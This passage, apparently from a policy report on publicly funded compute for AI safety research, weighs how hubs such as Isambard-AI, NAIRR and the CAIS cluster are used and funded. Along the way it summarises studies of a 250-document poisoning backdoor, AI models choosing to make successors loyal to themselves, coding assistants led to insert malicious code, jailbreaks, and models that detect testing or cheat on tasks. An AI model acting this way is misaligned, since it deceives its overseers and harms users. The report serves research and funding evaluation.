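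If holding office is worth 50 to the politician and the wasteful centre raises the chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, the expected gain from building it is 5. The politician will build it if he or she loses less than 5 by giving up the useful project.

Despite the resemblance, this white elephant model doesn't explain China's local data centres well, because Communist Party superiors, rather than voters, decide whether provincial leaders keep their jobs. Local officials saw data centres as a way to attract investment and improve their standing. Shaanxi built 22 large ones even though the central government hadn't chosen it as a hub. An official can win promotion for opening a centre and move on before anyone checks how much it is used. President Xi Jinping complained at a party meeting, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" Some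 companies had other motives. Ahanova's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, which relays MIT Technology Review, describes firms that used AI centres to get cheap land or subsidised electricity, some of which they resold.

India holds competitive elections, but its subsidised chips don't fit this explanation well either. They belong to many private companies, which can rent them to foreign customers if a new government ends the subsidy, so no region has to re-elect anyone to keep them. A simpler explanation is that politicians and the press follow the number of chips. In February 2026 an opposition MP told parliament that about 34,000 GPUs were far too few, according to The Free Press Journal's *GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion*. Most of the pool was idle at the time. *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* reports that the ministry has since raised the total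 to 62,000 and is aiming for 200,000.

The tax breaks and cheap land that Indian states separately offer commercial data centres are closer to what Robinson and Torvik described, because they reward particular places. But the states justify these incentives by promising jobs that Rhodium Group thinks the industry can't deliver. A data centre that employs few local people gives a region little reason to be loyal to the politician who brought it.

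EuroHPC might fit the model better, since each host country gets a machine that others help to pay for. But without figures on use and benefits, nobody can tell whether any of its machines is wasteful. Utilisation figures alone wouldn't be enough, because a supercomputer that is free to use could be busy every night with work worth less than the machine costs.

### Busy machines are the likelier problem

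The Chinese and Indian cases can't show how often public hardware stands idle, partly because journalists have more reason to write about an empty data centre than a busy one. They also differ from AIRR and NAIRR because most of the Chinese centres needed paying customers and Indian users pay more than half the bill. The causes that left those chips idle would therefore affect a safety group at a free hub very differently.

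| Cause of idle chips | Where reported | Likely effect on a safety group at a free hub |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from users | China | Small, since most experiments can run remotely |
| Unsuitable chips | China | Large if the group has no engineer to adapt its code |
| Price | India | None while access is free |
| Slow approval, strict eligibility | India | Large for students and new groups |
| Late installation | India | Temporary |
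| Too few skilled operators | China | Large, but experienced computing centres can avoid it |
| Too few skilled users | Little direct evidence | Large for beginners, but other fields fill the gap |

A free national machine is unlikely to stand idle, for the reason given in the last row. Climate scientists, chemists and biologists have used supercomputers for decades and can fill almost any number of free hours. If safety researchers apply late, lack experience or never apply, the machine still runs at full load and its managers can accurately report high utilisation. In Britain and the United States, a hub is more likely to fail AI safety in this way than by standing idle. This failure is also harder to notice, because the hardware stays busy when a chemistry project takes a safety project's place.

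AIRR's and NAIRR's application records would show whether new safety groups were applying. Managers would also need to compare the hours those groups received with the hours they used, because a group that leaves most of its grant unused has a different problem from one that never applies.

Hubs can also make cheap use of the time that every scheduler leaves idle. Many supercomputers let users submit low-priority jobs that start when chips are free and stop when somebody with a grant needs the chips. Safety researchers often test a model on thousands of separate questions, and they can split that work into short runs that lose little if interrupted. Low-priority jobs would not help anyone who has to retrain a very large model on 200 chips at once.

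## Safety projects that have run on subsidised compute

A hub can be heavily used without outsiders learning what its safety users achieved, but a few projects have published enough detail to trace them from the compute they used to their results. For each project, it matters who supervised the work, who paid the staff and whether they could have done the same work elsewhere.

### Training models on stories about AI

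Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. Geodesic Research, part of Meridian Cambridge, wanted to know whether such writing makes models behave worse. The cleanest test is to train the same model several times on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using Isambard-AI among other resources.

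Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented news stories, papers and fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the data. The invented documents for one of these models showed an AI behaving badly when the stakes were high, while those for the other showed it behaving well.

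The researchers then gave every model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or to the model itself. The invented documents covered about two-thirds of the scenarios. The researchers held back the rest to test whether the models had learned anything more general.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
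|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the new scenarios and persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When Tice and colleagues told the finished assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one.

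The evidence that bad examples cause misalignment is more mixed than the hub's own account suggests. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that bad role models "did indeed produce misaligned behaviours". In the main experiment, they raised the rate of misaligned answers by six percentage points on the scenarios the examples covered and had no effect on the others. After further training, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Bad examples had a lasting effect only when the researchers added them late in training. These results all come from small models choosing between two written answers, which is very different from an AI agent acting on its own.

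Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, twice a full Gateway grant. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is $60,000. The ordinary model reused most of an earlier run, so the main comparison needed three new ones, which would have cost about $180,000 in rented chips. A well-funded group could have paid that, but someone with the $12,000 that MATS fellows could request could not have paid for even one run. Even with free hours, Tice and colleagues didn't have enough compute to repeat each run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

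The team also had experience, as one of its six members, Kyle O'Brien, had worked on the earlier model used as the baseline. They relied on free training software from groups such as EleutherAI, so they didn't have to write their own code to spread a model across many chips. Three of the six worked at Geodesic, one at Oxford and one at AISI, and one had no institution. In the acknowledgements, they thank the Bristol centre, Cambridge Inference and Lindley Lentati for making the compute-heavy work possible, but don't name anyone who paid the salaries.

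The project has probably reduced the compute that later work needs. Adding good examples only in the last tenth of training brought most of the benefit, and Geodesic has released its models and documents. Another group could therefore start from a nearly finished model and test a new idea using perhaps 2,000 GPU-hours, well within a Gateway grant. According to the University of Bristol, OpenAI has already used Geodesic's documents in its own experiments.

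### Hiding a flaw with 250 documents

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to slip harmful text into a model's training data. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a flaw that stays hidden until somebody types a particular phrase. In earlier studies, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

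Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and trained every combination three times.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. This simple attack, at least, therefore doesn't seem to get harder as models grow. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the flaw it creates survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but in a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened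 the flaw.

A standard rule gives a rough idea of the cost:

calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule gives about 220,000 GPU-hours for all 72 models, assuming the chips work about as fast as they did in Geodesic's runs. That is 22 full Gateway grants, or around $660,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

It is unclear how much of this work ran on a public machine. Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two colleagues at the company. According to the acknowledgements, the smaller experiments on a family of open models ran on Baskerville, a publicly funded machine in Birmingham. The acknowledgements also mention Isambard-AI but don't specify which experiments ran on it. The University of Bristol nonetheless presents the 250-document result as one of Isambard-AI's successes.

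Anthropic has far more chips than the study needed, so it could almost certainly have run the main experiment without public help. Public compute may have mattered more at the start. Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and Xander Davies of AISI ran the experiments that suggested the central idea. A company researcher then tested it at a scale that few outside groups can afford. On this reading, small public grants can help outside researchers find a good question, but those researchers may still need a company or a much larger grant to answer it properly.

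### AISI's part in both projects

AISI staff co-wrote both papers, and the two safety projects among Bristol's ten stories both list the institute as a partner. AISI is also unusually well prepared to use Isambard-AI. It has relied on the machine since the pilot phases, for everything from daily coding to training large models, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). Its staff have government salaries and colleagues who have trained large models before. The two projects are good evidence that Isambard-AI is useful to a government institute and its partners, but a lecturer with two students and no such partner could have a very different experience.

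The papers also differ in their independence. No author on the Geodesic paper listed a frontier company as an employer. In the poisoning study, Anthropic staff ran the main experiment, so it falls at least partly outside this report's definition of independent research. The result is awkward for every developer that trains on web text, including Anthropic, and there is no sign that the company softened it.

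Dependence on government is harder to avoid. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds Isambard-AI, AISI and some of the grants AISI awards. A British safety group could get its compute, expert adviser and salaries from one department, and lose all three if ministers changed their priorities.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he used to expect most good safety work to happen inside companies, because of their scale and their access to the newest models. He now thinks only part of it has to happen there. In his view, company teams tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies, and outside organisations might find the strategies that work.

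One NAIRR project looks more like the independent research that supporters of hubs hope for. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR machines to study AI coding assistants and found that an attacker could make the assistants insert malicious code while their output still looked normal. NSF mentions no company or government institute among the project's partners, and it doesn't report whether the team has stayed in safety research.

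### One large model with many users

Neither of the British studies required looking inside a very large model. A researcher who wants to do that has to keep the model loaded, which takes 13 H100 chips for a model with a trillion parameters. Over three months, that uses about 28,000 GPU-hours, or nearly three full Gateway grants, even though the chips are idle most of the time.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project at Northeastern University in Boston, keeps models loaded on shared machines, which avoids the waste of running a separate copy for each researcher. On their own computers, researchers write a short program specifying which of the model's internal values to record or change while it processes a piece of text. They send the program to the Fabric, which runs it on a shared copy of the model and returns only the results.

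If a model answers one version of a question truthfully and another falsely, a researcher can copy some of the internal values from the first run into the second and see whether the false answer becomes true. If it does, those values probably help determine whether the model answers truthfully. Repeating this for different parts of the model narrows down where the difference arises. Each test takes seconds of computing, so twenty groups could share 13 chips, or perhaps a few times that many at busy periods. Giving each group its own copy of the model would tie up 260 chips.

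David Bau warned in a keynote, *Cracking Open The Mystery of Large-Scale AI*, that NAIRR should not become "a shopping bag for GPUs", according to Internet2. His role as leader of the Fabric helps to explain the warning. If every group takes its own chips, each has to work out for itself how to run a huge model. The Fabric's engineers solve that problem once for everyone. Users still need a good question and somebody to check their reasoning, but they need much less of the engineering experience that small groups often lack.

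The service resembles the structured access that GovAI proposed for NAIRR in 2022, except that it works with models anyone can download. It can't give researchers access to a company's private model without the company's agreement, and it would not have helped Geodesic, which had to train models from scratch. NSF reports that the Fabric uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a public cluster in Illinois, but doesn't say how many users or papers it has had. The engineers could run the same service on rented chips, but somebody would have to pay for the chips all year, and no single research group has much reason to.

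### A charity's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, has run a compute hub just for safety researchers. Its cluster has 256 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, and a user support team. That is less than 5 per cent of Isambard-AI's chip count, but the safety projects don't have to compete for time with climate or drug design projects.

CAIS lists 16 professors among the users, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. It also lists about 50 papers. One described an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models, and another showed how to detect a model's lies by asking it unrelated follow-up questions. No comparable list of safety papers seems to exist for AIRR or NAIRR.

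Not everything on the list can be credited to the cluster. One paper describes removing nearly all of the safety refusals from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, which the researchers could surely have found elsewhere. The professors already had salaries and students, and some had other sources of chips. Bau is an author of five of the papers, and his Fabric also runs on NAIRR resources. If CAIS and NSF each counted all the work of groups like his, some research would be counted twice.

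CAIS has since restricted access, and by September 2025 it was accepting new outside users only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. This directs the compute to groups that also have money for staff, which the evidence on complements supports, but it excludes newcomers who have good ideas and no funder.

The cluster's former users could provide an early test of whether research groups continue after free compute ends. An evaluator could compare what they published before and after losing access, but professors with permanent posts would probably keep publishing anyway, so their students' careers would be more informative.

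### Grants that combine money, chips and advice

AISI's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, pays for people as well as computing. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with a total of £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. The programme cost about an eighth as much as Isambard-AI.

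Successful teams can spend the money on salaries, including for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. They can also get credits for commercial cloud computing and regular advice from an AISI researcher. The advice begins before the award. Under the rules in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a research sponsor spends about three weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its method, plan and budget, but has no vote on whether the team gets the grant.

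A grant to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, pays five people to work full time for two years on models that detect when they are being tested and behave differently as a result (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Awards in this round went up to £1 million, so each year of a researcher's time cost at most about £100,000. At that price, £27 million would pay for 135 people for two years, in a field with roughly 600 full-time technical researchers. The true number will be lower where teams spend on computing or overheads, and some of those people would have worked on safety anyway.

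Canada contributed four of the projects. Each gets $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents, and Yonatan Kahn is using simulated physics data to study how models learn.

The other two Canadian projects, by Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang of the Alberta institute Amii, apply statistics. Kong is testing whether continual retraining can correct a model that has started to cheat on its tasks, according to Amii (2026). Jiang is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model fails once in a million tries, a run of 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of missing the failure. A better statistical method could help more with this problem than a hundred times as many chips.

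The NAIRR Task Force hoped that access to computing would bring new people into AI research. The Alignment Project has brought several grantees into safety research from other fields, including economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford, but it offers salaries and advice as well as computing. These researchers may return to their old subjects when their grants end.

The programme is less suitable for beginners. It does not pay for training, because AISI expects teams to have the skills already, and applicants without a record of relevant work are less likely to succeed. Doctoral students can't lead a project unless their university employs them, but they can still learn by working on a professor's grant.

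Companies have some influence over the programme. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, according to the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI describes its contribution as support for independent research. AISI decides any limits on publication case by case, so whether a project meets this report's definition depends on its contract. The ELLIS team plans to release its results openly.

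Other funders offer parts of the same package. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, provides grants, computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers only credits for its own model-training service in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

| Programme | Money for people | Computing | Other help | Who can get it |
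|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Yes, within grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Cloud credits | AISI adviser | Experienced teams; now closed |
| Foresight hubs | Grants available | Yes | Office and colleagues | Mainly people who will work on site |
| CAIS cluster | No | Time on 256 chips | Technical support | New outside users need a Schmidt Sciences grant |
| Thinking Machines | No | Up to $50,000 in credits | None announced | Safety projects on downloadable models |

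The Alignment Project may not continue in this form. In February 2026 the government announced a second round for that summer, but with the year almost over, it has apparently not opened. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

During 2026 several members of the AISI team that ran the programme also left to start a non-profit, Resolution, headed by Irving. The departures and the dropped round may be unrelated. Irving gave family reasons for leaving, and AISI gave no reason for dropping the round. But the departures show how much a programme built on expert advice depends on a few people. Even with its cloud credits intact, AISI can't easily replace a senior researcher who knew which proposals were sound.

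The independent community has gained from the move, even though AISI has lost. Resolution wants to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, mostly in Berkeley. It has chosen to stay outside the AI companies partly so that it can speak freely if it finds that alignment is harder than the companies think. Its first funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, has granted it $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's budget. $52 million of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

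Resolution does not plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring. Like the employers MATS interviewed, it sees a shortage of experienced researchers, and it admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

### How success stories mislead

The University of Bristol chose ten of the roughly 1,000 projects from Isambard-AI's first year to write about. Even if only 5 per cent of the projects had gone well, it would have had about 50 successes to choose from, so readers can't judge from the list how often the machine leads to good research.

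The university also says the teams did work they "couldn't do anywhere else". One of the ten projects, a model of air pollution, took two days on eight chips, or 384 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,150 to rent. Geodesic's three main runs used more than 150 times as many GPU-hours, so the claim is much more believable for Geodesic than for the pollution project.

A complete list of projects would remove that problem but leave a harder one, because reviewers try to give grants to the groups most likely to succeed. Imagine that 75 per cent of winning groups publish a good safety paper, compared with 30 per cent of losing groups. If the winners are better researchers, 60 per cent of them might have published without the grant. The difference then has two parts:

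75 − 30 = (75 − 60) + (60 − 30)

The grant accounts for 15 of the 45 percentage points, and reviewers choosing stronger groups accounts for the other 30. Among 60 funded projects, the programme would have produced nine extra papers, although its annual report could truthfully list 45 papers.

Funders can try to choose projects that need their support. UK AISI says its Challenge Fund, a separate scheme with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have a reason to promise this whether or not it is true. This requirement also conflicts with the usual preference for teams with a strong record, since those teams can often find money elsewhere.

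The Alignment Project's shortlist allows the same kind of comparison as MATS's waiting list, because AISI turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals. An evaluator could compare the careers of researchers on the 60 funded teams and the 41 rejected ones after the grants end, in about 2028 for two-year projects. With groups this small, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. The rejected teams also had three weeks of help from an AISI researcher, so the comparison would not measure any benefit from that help.
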